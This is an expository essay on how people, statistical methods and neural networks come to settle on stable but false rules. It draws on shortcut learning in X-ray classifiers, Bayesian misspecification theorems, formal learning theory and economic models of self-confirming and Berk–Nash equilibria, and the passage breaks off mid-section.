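# Stable but wrong: how learners settle on false rules, and how to tell stability from structure

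## Stability, accuracy and structure

People, animals, groups and computer programs all form rules from experience, including beliefs, expectations about which events follow others, ways of sorting cases, and habits. A learner is anything that changes its rules in response to data. Most learners change their rules less as data accumulate. This often means that the learner has found out how things are, but a learner can also settle on a false rule, apply it consistently and never be surprised. Philosophers, statisticians, economists, psychologists and computer scientists have studied how this happens and how an observer could tell a rule that merely lasts from one that reflects how the world works.

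Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, used real chest X-rays from the PadChest collection. They picked the training images so that every enlarged heart came from one X-ray projection, with the beam entering at the chest, and every normal heart came from the other, with the beam entering at the back. They then trained a neural network (a program that adjusts many numerical weights until its outputs match the given labels) to tell enlarged hearts from normal ones. Training went smoothly. On new images that kept the link between disease and projection, the network was right 97.9 per cent of the time. On images that broke the link, accuracy fell to about 40 per cent. The researchers had not altered any images or supplied any false labels. Most likely the network had learned to recognise the direction of the beam, though to anyone who watched only the training, it would have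 seemed to be getting steadily better at detecting enlarged hearts.

### Two kinds of stability

A rule is stable over time if it stops changing, or changes less and less, as more data arrive. It is stable across repetitions if learning again, from a fresh sample or a different random start, gives nearly the same rule.

In *Bias and the Quantification of Stability*, Turney explains that he became interested in the second kind through a problem in factories. He had used a program that builds decision trees, which are flowcharts of simple questions, to predict when a manufacturing process would give a low yield. Different batches of data from the same process produced radically different trees, and the engineers lost confidence in them, even where Turney could show that the trees predicted well.

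His measure compares the rules f₁ and f₂ that a learner forms from two samples of the same process:

stability = the average, over pairs of samples, of P(f₁(a) = f₂(a))

Here a is a test case, and P is the probability that both rules give it the same answer. Turney prefers to draw the test cases evenly from all possible combinations of features, including ones that hardly ever occur. He explains why with the old story of a philosopher who defined a person as a featherless biped, and a pupil who responded by plucking a chicken. Two rules can agree on every familiar case just because two features always occur together in those cases, and only an unfamiliar case can then show that the rules differ.

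Such paired features are also one cause of the engineers' problem. If two measurements in a factory rise and fall together, the program may build its tree on one of them this month and on the other the next. Both trees can be accurate, meaning that they classify most new cases from the same process correctly. So accuracy does not require stability across repetitions. Stability over time does not require it either. A learner that adopts whichever measurement looks better at first and never reconsiders will always use the same rule, but an identical learner that started with another batch may use a different one.

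Stability without learning is even easier to get. Turney points out that a "learner" with a constant output is perfectly stable. A program that answers "healthy" for every patient gives the same rule whatever data it receives, and it has learned nothing. If one patient in a hundred is ill, it is still right 99 per cent of the time. More generally, Turney argues that strengthening a learner's bias, meaning its tendency to choose some rules over others, raises stability whichever rules it favours. Larger samples raise stability too, so a high score can come from plentiful evidence or a strong bias, and an observer cannot tell which from the score alone.

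A learner can also be perfectly repeatable without ever settling on a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) gives an example adapted from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. After each run of green emeralds, an inspector conjectures that all emeralds from some later point on will be blue, and moves that point further ahead whenever another green one turns up. If all emeralds are green, any two inspectors with this policy hold the same conjecture at each stage, but they keep changing it forever and it is always false.

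### Truth-tracking and structure

What the "healthy" program lacks, even when it is right, is any dependence on the patient. The philosopher Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, abridged from his book of 1981, made this dependence precise. Suppose a statement p is true and a person believes it. The belief tracks the truth if two further conditions hold:

- if p were not true, the person would not believe p;
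- if p were true, the person would believe p.

Henry, driving through the countryside, sees a barn and believes it is one. Unknown to him, the region is full of papier-mâché copies. His belief is true, but it fails the first condition because, if the object had not been a barn, it might well have been a copy, and he would still have believed it was a barn. The second condition concerns slightly different situations in which p is still true, so it can fail even when p is true and the person believes it. In a case that Nozick takes from Gilbert Harman, newspapers report a dictator's death and then falsely deny it. One man misses the denials and continues to believe the truth, but he would have stopped believing it if he had read the later editions.

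Nozick had to add a proviso about method to handle cases like this one. A grandmother sees her grandson running about and believes he is well. If he had been ill, the family would have kept him at home and lied to her, so she would have believed it anyway. Nozick answers by holding her method fixed. If she had *looked* at him when he was sick, she would have seen that he was sick. Barrington, in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, objects that Nozick offers no principled way to say what counts as the same method. If the method is "looking at the grandson", a sick grandson might have been sitting quietly with a book, and she would not have noticed that he was ill. If the method is "watching him zip around", its description already includes the evidence that he is well, and no belief formed that way could vary with his health.

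Barrington offers thirteen counterexamples to the claim that knowledge *is* tracking, and some are hard to dismiss. For example, he is sure that Socrates was not thinking about the new PlayStation as he took the hemlock, but he would be just as sure in the remote world where Socrates was. Even if tracking fails as a definition of knowledge, it can still describe how a rule depends on the facts, which is enough for studying stable error. The worry about method still applies, because to ask whether a learner tracks something, one has to say what stays fixed (normally the learning procedure and the way the data come in) and what varies. Zhang and colleagues came close to testing Nozick's first condition in an experiment. When they exchanged the projections, a network that tracked the state of the heart would have kept its accuracy.

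Tracking does not require stability over time. Someone who keeps looking out of the window to check for rain may change her mind ten times in an afternoon and be right throughout.

Structure is a property of the world that a rule may or may not capture. It is a relation in the process that produces the data, and it continues to hold when sampling, circumstances or other causes change. The idea is close to what Woodward (1997) calls invariance. He argues that explanations must appeal to generalisations that stay stable under certain sorts of changes, and that such relations in principle support intervention, so that changing one side changes the other. Few relations survive every change, so a claim of structure is incomplete until someone says which changes it covers.

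A learner can track events without capturing the structure behind them. The owner of a household barometer may predict storms rather well from its needle, but the relation between needle and storm fails as soon as a child moves the needle by hand, while the relation between air pressure and weather still holds. Conversely, a student might draw a law of physics out of a hat and believe it for life. If the law happens to be true, her belief matches structure and is perfectly stable, but it doesn't track the truth, because she would have believed any other law she drew just as firmly.

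Structure can also come with poor accuracy. Suppose a drug raises the chance of recovery from 10 to 20 per cent in every hospital that tries it. This relation is robust and worth knowing, but a doctor who predicted recovery for each treated patient would still be wrong four times in five, and some small trials would detect the effect while others would miss it.

### How evidence moves a belief

Much of the mathematical work on stable error describes learners who follow Bayes' rule. Such a learner begins with a prior, a probability for each hypothesis before the data come in. When data d arrive, the new probability of a hypothesis h is

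P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

The learner multiplies the old probability of h by the probability of the new observation if h is true, then rescales so that the probabilities of all the hypotheses add up to one. For example, if a coin is either fair or loaded to land heads 80 per cent of the time, and the learner thinks the two equally likely, a single head raises the probability that the coin is loaded from 50 to about 62 per cent.

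How fast evidence accumulates depends on how differently the hypotheses predict. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence: the average log-likelihood that a learner loses by predicting with distribution q when distribution p generates the data. Summed over all possible outcomes x, it is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

If the coin really is loaded, each toss moves the logarithm of the odds towards the truth by about 0.19 on average (in natural logarithms), which is the divergence of the fair-coin hypothesis from the truth. An undecided learner who sees 24 heads in 30 tosses reaches odds of roughly 325 to 1 that the coin is loaded. A learner who began at a million to one against it needs about 72 typical tosses to reach even odds.

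### What a reliable method can promise

Formal learning theory, a branch of mathematics and philosophy that goes back to Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold in the 1960s, provides a standard for success. A method is reliable if it eventually settles on the right answer and stays with it, whatever observations it receives.

The encyclopedia's first example is an ornithologist who examines ravens one at a time to find out whether all of them are black. A sceptical ornithologist never goes beyond the evidence, so she offers no opinion unless a non-black raven appears, and then she concludes that not all are black. A bold one conjectures that all ravens are black on seeing the first black one, and drops the conjecture only if she sees a raven of another colour. If a non-black raven eventually appears, both end up right. If only black ravens ever appear, the bold ornithologist is right from the start,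 while the sceptic never answers the question. Only the bold method is reliable here, because it reaches the right answer in both cases.

The bold ornithologist cannot tell when she has reached the right answer. Suppose she decides to declare the matter closed after seeing a thousand black ravens. In a possible world where the first thousand ravens she sees are black and the next is white, she would have the same evidence at that point and make the same declaration, which would be false. The argument works for any number she might choose. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "all ravens are black" is refutable but not verifiable, because some finite run of observations will refute it if it is false, but no finite run can establish it if it is true. The entry borrows William James's phrase that "no bell tolls" when inquiry has reached the right answer. At any given moment,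 a reliable learner who is still wrong may therefore be indistinguishable from one who is already right.

A learner who keeps a belief until it is refuted can also stay wrong for ever. Suppose that either all but a finite number of swans are white or all but a finite number are black, and an inquirer starts by believing the first. From then on she sees only black swans. She can treat every one as an exception, so her belief is stable and consistent with all her evidence, but false. She would reach the truth if she instead switched whenever more than 70 per cent of the swans so far had the other colour, because the exceptions must eventually run out and the true colour's share will then rise past 70 per cent. This error therefore comes from her policy, since a better one would have corrected it on the same evidence.

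Reliability is stricter than Nozick's tracking condition in one respect, because it covers every world that the inquirer's background assumptions allow, not only the nearby ones. It is weaker in another, because it requires success only eventually. Some theorists think even that is too strict. *Criteria of Learning*, a textbook chapter, presents convergence on a single correct hypothesis as a model of both accuracy and stability, and then loosens each requirement. The accuracy requirement could be loosened so that a learner might count as successful with a rule that errs on a limited number of cases, since physicists kept explaining things with Newtonian mechanics long after they knew that it failed for the dispersion of X-rays. The stability requirement could be loosened because children may never stabilise on exactly one grammar.

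### Four sources of stable error

The guarantee for the ravens depends on four conditions that are easy to overlook: the true hypothesis was among those considered, the ornithologist would eventually see a raven that could settle the question if one existed, she made the observations herself, and she saw colours correctly. If any of these conditions fails, a learner can settle on a false hypothesis.

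The truth may not be among the hypotheses, in which case the learner can at best settle on the false hypothesis that fits the data most closely. A prior can have nearly the same effect if it gives the truth a probability of zero, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, and zero stays zero. A very small starting probability in principle only causes a delay, like the 72 tosses, as long as informative data keep coming.

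Data that could expose a false rule may not keep coming, because the learner's own choices can hide it. If two hypotheses predict the same results for everything the learner does, the KL divergence between those predictions is zero and no amount of experience will separate them. In a learning trap, the false rule itself makes the learner avoid the cases that would correct it. A false belief can also persist while some informative data still arrives. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) models a decision maker who overrates her own ability but is willing to revise that view. Near a false belief that fits her experience, her actions still vary, but by less and less, so the total information they will ever yield is finite. If her initial belief is concentrated enough, that total may never be enough to dislodge it, whereas a steady supply of informative data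 would eventually overcome a strong prior.

A learner's data may come from other learners. Someone who watches what earlier people chose gets evidence about both their opinions and the world, and has to guess how the two are related. *Social Learning with Selective Sampling* (2026) models people who see only some of their predecessors' choices. A person who misunderstands what they are seeing can mistake a missing choice for a definite one. Arbitrarily small misunderstandings of this kind can prevent people from learning the truth, even in settings where people who understood what they saw would have learned it.

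Finally, the signal a learner learns from may be biased. If someone weighs himself every day on a scale that reads two kilograms too high, the average of his readings will grow more stable but remain two kilograms too high. Zhang and colleagues prove for a minimal model that a persistent bias can make learning settle away from the true objective, even when the standard conditions for stable convergence hold. This can happen without any false data. In their X-ray example, every label was correct, and the bias came entirely from which images they had put together.

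## Proofs about learners who only observe

An astronomer who records the brightness of a star does not affect what she sees. For learners who only observe, mathematicians can often work out where a belief will end up. Sometimes the learner becomes nearly certain of a false hypothesis.

### The closest hypothesis wins

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied misspecified Bayesian learners, whose hypotheses do not include the true process. He proved that under certain conditions nearly all of such a learner's probability ends up on the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth.

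For two hypotheses the proof is short. Let p be the true distribution and q₁ and q₂ the hypotheses. After n independent observations, Bayes' rule gives

log [P(q₁ | data) / P(q₂ | data)] = log [P(q₁) / P(q₂)] + Σ log [q₁(xᵢ) / q₂(xᵢ)]

The prior contributes a constant. By the law of large numbers, the average of the n terms in the sum approaches D(p‖q₂) − D(p‖q₁). If q₁ is closer to the truth than q₂, this limit is positive, so the logarithm of the odds on q₁ grows in proportion to n, even if q₁ is false.

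Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner allows only two possibilities, that it lands heads with probability 0.2 or with probability 0.6, and thinks them equally likely. The divergences are

D(0.5‖0.2) = ½ log(0.5/0.2) + ½ log(0.5/0.8) ≈ 0.223

D(0.5‖0.6) = ½ log(0.5/0.6) + ½ log(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.020

Each toss therefore adds an average of about 0.203 to the log odds on 0.6. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the learner gives odds of about 640 million to one on the false hypothesis that the probability of heads is 0.6.

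This belief has both kinds of stability. It hardly changes with more tosses, and if many people with the same two hypotheses each tossed a fair coin 1,000 times, fewer than one in a trillion would favour 0.2. The belief even depends partly on the coin, because a coin that landed heads less than about 39 per cent of the time would have led the learner to 0.2.

A misspecified learner may never settle on a belief, though. Berk showed that when several hypotheses tie for closest to the truth, the learner's probabilities need not converge. If a coin is fair and the learner considers only the hypotheses that heads has probability 0.4 or 0.6, each head multiplies the odds on 0.6 by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5. The learner will become almost certain of 0.6, later almost certain of 0.4, and keep switching forever.

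With infinitely many hypotheses, the proof needs more conditions, because the averages have to converge for all the hypotheses together. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) gives conditions under which Berk's conclusion still holds. Two counterexamples in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (2013) show that it can fail even if the prior puts some weight all around the closest hypothesis. Economists have since built Berk's criterion into Berk–Nash equilibrium, which covers learners whose actions affect their data.

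### Comparing predictions with data

Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with one another. If they all fit badly, the bad fit cancels out when the learner rescales the probabilities to add up to one. To notice the problem, she has to compare what she expects with what happens. In 1,000 tosses she expects 600 heads, with a standard deviation of √(1000 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 15.5. She sees about 500, which is more than six standard deviations below 600 and far too large a gap to attribute to chance.

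However, the check takes many tosses to become useful. After 100 tosses she expects 60 heads and sees about 50, a gap of only two standard deviations, which could well be chance. Yet she already prefers 0.6 to 0.2 by hundreds of millions to one. Her confidence in one hypothesis over the other therefore doesn't show how well either fits.

She also can't learn from a failed check which hypothesis is right, and a passed check covers only the feature she looked at. If she tests whether a coin is fair by counting heads, a device that strictly alternates heads and tails would pass, though the order of the results would reveal the pattern.

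Some errors pass every check of this kind. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026) describes a worker with a stagnant career who wants to know whether to blame her ability, q, or her circumstances, c, both on a scale from 0 to 1. She observes two results. Apart from random noise, the first equals q(c − d) and the second q(q − c), where d is a fixed number between 0 and 1, and both average zero. Two explanations predict exactly the same data. She may have no ability, whatever her circumstances, or her ability and her circumstances may both equal d, so that she is productive but her situation cancels it out.

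Berk's theorem does not settle which of the two explanations she will come to believe. Jin proves that she will blame herself if her prior is smooth and positive everywhere, because more of the explanations close to self-blame fit the data almost as well. Zero ability requires only one condition (q = 0), while the other explanation requires two (q = d and c = d), so her prior puts much more probability near the line q = 0 than near the single point where q and c both equal d. As data accumulate, the odds on self-blame grow roughly with the square root of the number of observations. A worker who is able but unlucky will therefore still become convinced that she has no ability. Her belief about herself is false and does not track the truth, even though her hypotheses include the truth and her predictions are perfect.

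### A prior that surrounds the truth

The learner with the coin had ruled out the truth, so a natural remedy is a prior that rules nothing out. This remedy works for a learner who wants to know how often each value occurs, if the observations can take only finitely many values. In 1963 Freedman showed in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* that belief in this case converges on the truth exactly when the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth. With infinitely many possible values, the remedy can fail completely. Freedman proved that for any false distribution, there is a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth and still leads the learner to certainty in that false distribution.

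In an example from Diaconis and Freedman (1986), *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, each data point is the number of attempts needed to get a first success when each attempt succeeds with probability 1/4 (a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4). The learner's belief converges on the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4, so the learner becomes certain that the number 1 makes up three quarters of the data when it makes up only a quarter.

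One prior with this effect puts half the probability on the false distribution and divides the other half among cut-off copies of the true one, where copy N keeps the true proportions for the numbers 1 to N and rules out anything larger. Copies with a large enough N are arbitrarily close to the truth, so every neighbourhood of the truth has positive probability. But a number larger than N eventually appears and refutes copy N. The copies not yet refuted fit the data better than the false distribution by a factor of about nine per observation, but this doesn't help if their starting weights are small enough. For example, if copy N starts with a weight proportional to exp(−2^N), copy 10 has a starting probability below 10⁻⁴⁴⁰. It lasts about 18 observations on average, and in that time its better fit improves its odds by a factor of about 10¹⁷.

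Freedman traced the problem to the rare, large values. At any stage the learner has information about only finitely many values but must draw conclusions about all of them, so a strong prejudice about the rest can ruin her whole estimate. She could still discover the error by checking her predictions, since in 1,000 observations she would expect 750 ones and see about 250.

All this is consistent, despite an apparent contradiction, with a theorem that Joseph Doob proved in the 1940s. Loosely, if any method could identify the truth from the data, a Bayesian learner will converge on it, except for a set of possible truths to which her prior gives probability zero. The prior above gives all its probability to the false distribution and the cut-off copies, so if any of those generated the data, the learner would converge on it. The full geometric distribution has probability zero, even though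 every neighbourhood of it has positive probability, so it falls among the exceptions.

Freedman considered Doob's theorem completely satisfactory if nature picks the truth at random by a known law. But someone who chose her prior for convenience needs to know for which truths her beliefs will fail to converge correctly. Freedman showed that such failures are typical in a topological sense, because the combinations of prior and truth for which belief converges correctly form a "first category" set, a countable union of sets that are each too sparse to fill any region. Nobody draws a prior at random from the space of all priors, though, so this result doesn't measure how often learners fail in practice.

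### Safe priors and what failure requires

Learners can choose priors that avoid the problem. Freedman proved that, when the data are whole numbers, a family called tail-free priors converges on the truth whatever it is. In the simplest of these, the learner breaks a random piece off a stick of length 1 and takes its length as the probability of the number 1, then breaks a random fraction off what remains for the number 2, and so on, with each break independent of the others. She can also hold almost any opinion about, say, the first thousand numbers and use this procedure only for the rest. The widely used Dirichlet priors are tail-free.

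Small changes to the prior can undo the guarantee. Freedman and Diaconis (1983), in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, showed that belief may converge wrongly if the learner mixes a tail-free prior with a lump of probability on a single distribution. People have ordinary reasons to do this, such as testing whether a particular law holds exactly. *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (2026) argues that failure is not limited to highly contrived cases. In a special case of its result, which goes back to Ferguson and colleagues in 1992, the learner puts half her prior on one continuous distribution, such as a bell curve, and half on a Dirichlet prior centred on that curve. Any distribution drawn from a Dirichlet prior puts all its probability on separate points, so it would produce repeated values, but data from a continuous distribution never repeat.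 The learner therefore takes the absence of repeats as evidence for the bell curve, and becomes certain of it even if the data come from a different continuous distribution over the same range.

Diaconis and Freedman also examined a prior that a practising statistician had proposed for a routine problem, estimating the centre of a set of measurements whose errors are symmetric but otherwise unknown. When the errors have a certain distribution with three peaks, the Bayesian estimate from a large sample is close to a wrong value on one side of the centre about half the time, and close to a value equally far off on the other side the rest of the time. The ordinary mean or median would find the centre. In this case, at least, repeating the study would reveal the error, because two researchers would get answers on opposite sides about half the time.

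In the geometric example, every hypothesis near the truth is infinitely far from it in KL divergence, because each rules out something that happens. KL divergence matters here because of a theorem that Lorraine Schwartz proved in the 1960s. If the prior gives positive probability to the hypotheses within any given KL divergence of the truth, however small, then the learner's belief about the distribution of the data converges on the truth in a weak sense. The learner's density (the curve showing how probability is spread over the possible values) can still be wrong.

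Bariletto and Walker (2025), in *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency*, ask what must happen for a learner's density to stay wrong when Schwartz's condition holds. They know of only one example, which Andrew Barron constructed in 1988. The true density is flat between 0 and 1. The learner puts half her prior on jagged densities, which divide the interval into many tiny slots and equal 2 on half of them and 0 on the rest. After n observations, some jagged densities always equal 2 at every observed point, and these make the data 2ⁿ times as likely as the flat density does. The learner therefore becomes almost certain, infinitely many times, that the density is jagged.

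Bariletto and Walker prove that, in a broad class of models, any such failure requires a similar coincidence. The belief must keep returning to densities that fit the data exponentially better than the true density does, and the prior probability of those densities must shrink at almost exactly the rate at which their advantage grows. They argue that arranging this would require already knowing the true density. Barron's own learner would find the truth if it were any density in her model except the flat one. The result is good reason not to worry about failures like Barron's, at least where the advantage per observation stays bounded, as the proof requires. The proof does not cover the learner who mixed a bell curve with a Dirichlet prior, because her prior doesn't meet Schwartz's condition.

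### Passing over the best rule

Berk's learner ends up with the closest hypothesis she has. But in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford constructed a problem in which the learner never settles on the closest hypothesis, even though she gave it plenty of weight at the start.

Her hypotheses are classifiers, rules that answer yes or no about each case. One is good and errs on, say, 20 per cent of cases. Infinitely many others are bad. The bad ones are always correct on easy cases, but on hard cases each guesses independently at random. If 60 per cent of cases are hard, each bad classifier errs 30 per cent of the time.

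Suppose the learner follows the minimum description length principle (MDL) and picks the classifier that gives the shortest description of the data, counting the bits needed to name the classifier and to list its mistakes. In 1,000 cases the good classifier makes about 200 mistakes, which take about 717 bits to list. Any particular bad classifier has only a 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ chance of guessing all 600 hard cases correctly, but among the first 2⁶⁰⁰ or so there will probably be one that does. With one of the priors that Grünwald and Langford consider, naming that classifier takes about 619 bits, and it has no mistakes to list. So the learner picks it, even though it errs on 30 per cent of new cases. With more data it starts making mistakes, but by then another classifier further down the list has guessed all the hard cases correctly. The learner keeps changing classifiers, and the error rate stays at 30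 per cent.

Grünwald and Langford prove that when the best classifier errs 20 per cent of the time, MDL can stay at an error rate of almost 36 per cent however much data it gets. So can a learner who picks the single most probable classifier by Bayes' rule. A full Bayesian, who averages the predictions of all the classifiers, can stay at almost 26 per cent.

Two things combine to cause this. First, the learner's probability model is misspecified, because it assumes that a given classifier is as likely to err on one case as on any other. If one of her hypotheses had been exactly true, she would have converged to it by Doob's theorem, because her list of hypotheses is countable. Second, there are too many classifiers for the averages in Berk's argument to converge uniformly.

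The learner had enough information to do better. Another method picks the classifier with the lowest value of

training error + √[(ln(1/P(c)) + ln m) / 2m]

where P(c) is the prior probability of the classifier and m the number of cases. For the lucky classifier this comes to about 0.47. For the good one it is about 0.26, if its prior probability is one half. Grünwald and Langford prove that this method always approaches the lowest error rate available.

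They agree that nobody is likely to meet their exact problem in practice. They checked whether their way of turning classifiers into probabilities was reasonable by describing the problem to three Bayesians, who all said they would do the same. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) reports a related failure in linear regression, a much more common method, and proposes a repair.

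A richer set of hypotheses doesn't necessarily help either. In another of Grünwald and Langford's examples, one of three classifiers is right in each case and the other two make the same random guess. Each errs a third of the time. If the learner also allows mixtures of the three, an equal mixture has a smaller KL divergence from the truth than any single classifier. But the mixture gives the answer that two of the classifiers share, so it errs half the time. The hypothesis that best predicts the probabilities can therefore be worse at the task the learner wanted it for.

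### Separating accuracy from stability

Grünwald and Langford's learner has a steady error rate but no steady rule. Formal learning theory studies such combinations in a setting without chance. The learner sees the values f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on of an unknown function, and after each one guesses a computer program for the whole function. Case, Jain and Ngo Manguelle (1994), in *Refinements of Inductive Inference by Popperian and Reliable Machines*, set out the two main standards of success:

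- explanatory learning (Ex): from some point on the learner always gives the same program, and it computes f;
- behaviourally correct learning (Bc): from some point on every program the learner gives computes f, but the programs may differ.

A learner who always guesses the simplest polynomial through the values so far succeeds in the first sense with every polynomial. After 0, 1 and 4 she guesses x², and if that is right she never changes her mind. But no learner can do this for all computable functions, as *Strong Separation of Learning Classes* recalls. An opponent can defeat any learner by choosing the values and always looking for a continuation that will make her change her guess. If there always is one, the resulting function makes her change her guess for ever. If at some point there is none, she keeps the same guess however the function continues, so she is wrong about all the continuations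 but one.

Learners can master more if they may make a few errors. Write Ex¹ for explanatory learning in which the final program may be wrong (or give no answer) at one input, Ex² for two, and Ex* for any finite number, and likewise for Bc. Each name stands for the collections of functions that some learner can master by that standard. Case and colleagues list the results:

Ex ⊂ Ex¹ ⊂ Ex² ⊂ … ⊂ Ex* ⊂ Bc ⊂ Bc¹ ⊂ … ⊂ Bc*

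Each step makes it possible to learn more than the step before. The step from Ex* to Bc shows how a learner can give up stability to gain accuracy. Suppose she has settled on a program with finitely many errors. She can attach a table of all the values she has seen, which overrides the program wherever it applies. Once the table extends past the last error, every program she gives is correct. But she doesn't know when that has happened, so she keeps extending the table and never gives the same program twice.

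At the top of the hierarchy, a single learner can master every computable function in the sense of Bc*. Case and colleagues note that the collections in Bc are exactly those for which some learner eventually predicts every next value correctly. But the collection of all computable functions is not in Bc, so any learner who masters it in the sense of Bc* must, for some function, fail to predict the next value infinitely often, even though each of her later theories is wrong at only finitely many inputs.

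*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) goes further and allows infinitely many errors, as long as their rate is limited. The learner sees example strings from an unknown language and has to produce correct strings of its own, a simple model of what language models do. For some collections of languages, no algorithm can meet even this looser standard, because an opponent can prevent it from ever producing a correct string.

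Case and colleagues also consider learners for whom stability would guarantee accuracy. Given any computable function, such a learner either settles on a correct program or never settles. (They call this reliability, in a different sense from the one in the raven example.) The guarantee prevents a learner from mastering some collections that an ordinary learner can master. One example is the collection of functions whose first value is the code number of a program that computes the whole function. An ordinary learner can read the first value, give that program and never change her mind, and she will be right about every function in the collection. If she met a function outside it, she would do the same and be wrong for ever. Case and colleagues prove that no learner with the guarantee can master this collection, even if both the guarantee and the standard of success allow the final program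 finitely many errors.

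## Proofs about learners whose choices produce their data

An astronomer with a false belief about a star still receives its light. But a shopkeeper who wrongly believes that a higher price would drive her customers away will not charge it, so she never sees the sales that would prove her wrong.

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, compared a seller who doesn't know the demand for her product to a gambler at a slot machine with two arms. Each pull earns money and gives information about that arm only. Rothschild showed that a seller who chooses from a finite set of prices and experiments optimally may still settle on the wrong price forever.

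Suppose the shopkeeper has one customer a day. At her usual price every customer buys and she earns 1. At a higher price she would earn 2 from each sale, but she doesn't know whether 60 or 30 per cent of customers would buy, which would bring in 1.2 or 0.6 a day on average. She thinks the better case is 75 per cent likely, so she expects 1.05 a day from the higher price and tries it. If the first customer refuses, Bayes' rule lowers that probability to 63 per cent. She now expects only 0.98 and goes back to the usual price. Customers buy at the usual price in either case, so her belief never changes again. If the higher price is in fact better, she still has a 40 per cent chance of giving it up after the first day.

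A seller who cares about the future would persist for longer. Say she values each day's profit at 90 per cent of the previous day's. After five refusals in a row, she thinks there is about a 15 per cent chance that the higher price is better. One more trial would cost her about 0.31 in expected profit, and the information would be worth only about 0.28 to her even if it settled the question, so she stops. If the higher price is in fact better, she has a 1 per cent chance of starting with five refusals, and other unlucky runs add to the risk that she wrongly gives it up.

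The opposite mistake corrects itself, because a shopkeeper who overrates the higher price will charge it and see customers refuse it. Customers who know that she is learning can make it harder for her to learn. In *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, buyers may refuse an offer for strategic reasons, and the seller often does best to post prices that reveal nothing useful.

### Beliefs that fit the learner's own data

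*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defined this kind of error for games, in which the result of each player's choice depends on what the others do. In a self-confirming equilibrium, every player does what is best given her beliefs about the others. Those beliefs are correct about everything that happens while they all keep playing this way, but may be false about what would happen if someone played differently. For example, an employee may never ask for a raise because she believes her manager would refuse, so she never learns that he would have agreed. A Nash equilibrium, the standard notion of a stable outcome in game theory, would also require her to be right about his answer.

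Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, notes that Pierpaolo Battigalli independently introduced the idea in 1987. Formenti also studies players who distrust their own models, and proves that for such players, more informative feedback shrinks the set of possible equilibria. For example, if the employee heard what happened when her colleagues asked for a raise, she might give up her belief.

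In a self-confirming equilibrium, the learner's predictions about her own data are exactly right. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, drop that requirement so that they can include misspecified learners. They build on Berk's result that belief moves to the closest hypothesis, but they measure closeness only where the learner's actions produce data. For a single learner, the distance of a hypothesis h from the truth is

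K(h) = Σ s(x) D(p(·|x) ‖ q_h(·|x))

Here s(x) is the share of the time she chooses action x, p(·|x) is the true distribution of its results, and q_h(·|x) is the distribution that h predicts. Actions she never takes have no weight. She is in a Berk–Nash equilibrium if two conditions hold:

- every action she takes is a best one given her belief;
- her belief gives probability only to hypotheses for which K is as small as possible.

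If her hypotheses include the truth, the smallest possible K is zero. She then correctly predicts the results of everything she does, and the equilibrium is self-confirming. If they don't, she may be wrong even about the results of actions she takes every day.

One of Esponda and Pouzo's examples is a monopolist who can charge 2 or 10. She sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high one, so she earns 68 or 20 on average. She believes that her sales equal a − b × price plus noise, but considers only values of a from 33 to 40 and of b from 3 to 3.5. The line through the true averages has a = 42 and b = 4, both outside those ranges. If she always charged 2, her best fit would be a = 40 and b = 3, and she would expect to earn 100 by charging 10. If she always charged 10, every best-fitting line would make 2 look more profitable. In the only Berk–Nash equilibrium, she charges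 2 in 35 cases out of 36 and 10 in the other, and believes that a = 40 and b = 10/3. She then expects to earn about 66.7 at either price, even though she keeps charging both and actually averages 68 at one and 20 at the other.

She could find the problem by checking her records, because she expects nearly 7 sales at the high price and gets 2. Checking records could not help the shopkeeper, whose predictions about her usual price are perfect.

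Esponda and Pouzo take another example from Tversky and Kahneman. An instructor comments on each student's performance and then watches a second one. The two performances are independent draws from the same bell curve, so her comments have no effect, but a better performance usually follows a bad one and a worse performance usually follows a good one. If she criticises everyone below average and praises everyone above it, the students she criticised improve by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, and those she praised decline by as much. Because she assumes that the second performance would have matched the first without her comments, she concludes that criticism works and praise does harm, and she begins to criticise some above-average performances too. She has plenty of data on both actions, but she never considers that the two performances might be independent.

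A false equilibrium belief can also be harmless. A worker who pays a progressive tax may wrongly believe that her marginal rate, the tax on an extra unit of income, is the same at every income. If she fits a straight line with an intercept to her tax bills, her estimate of the marginal rate is right on average for the effort she makes, so she works the right amount. If she assumes that her marginal and average rates are equal, she underestimates the tax on extra income and works too much.

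Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium. But learners who always choose exactly the best action may never reach some of these equilibria. Learners who ignore the future and make mistakes that gradually die out can converge to any equilibrium.

### Learning a slope from one's own actions

Many choices are matters of degree, such as how much to spend on advertising. A learner who keeps adjusting such a choice seems to be experimenting all the time. In *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto ask whether these adjustments teach her enough. In each period the learner chooses x and observes

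y = α + βx + ε

where ε is random noise from a standard bell curve. She knows the form of this equation but not α or β. Her prior is a bell curve over both numbers, so it rules nothing out, and she follows Bayes' rule.

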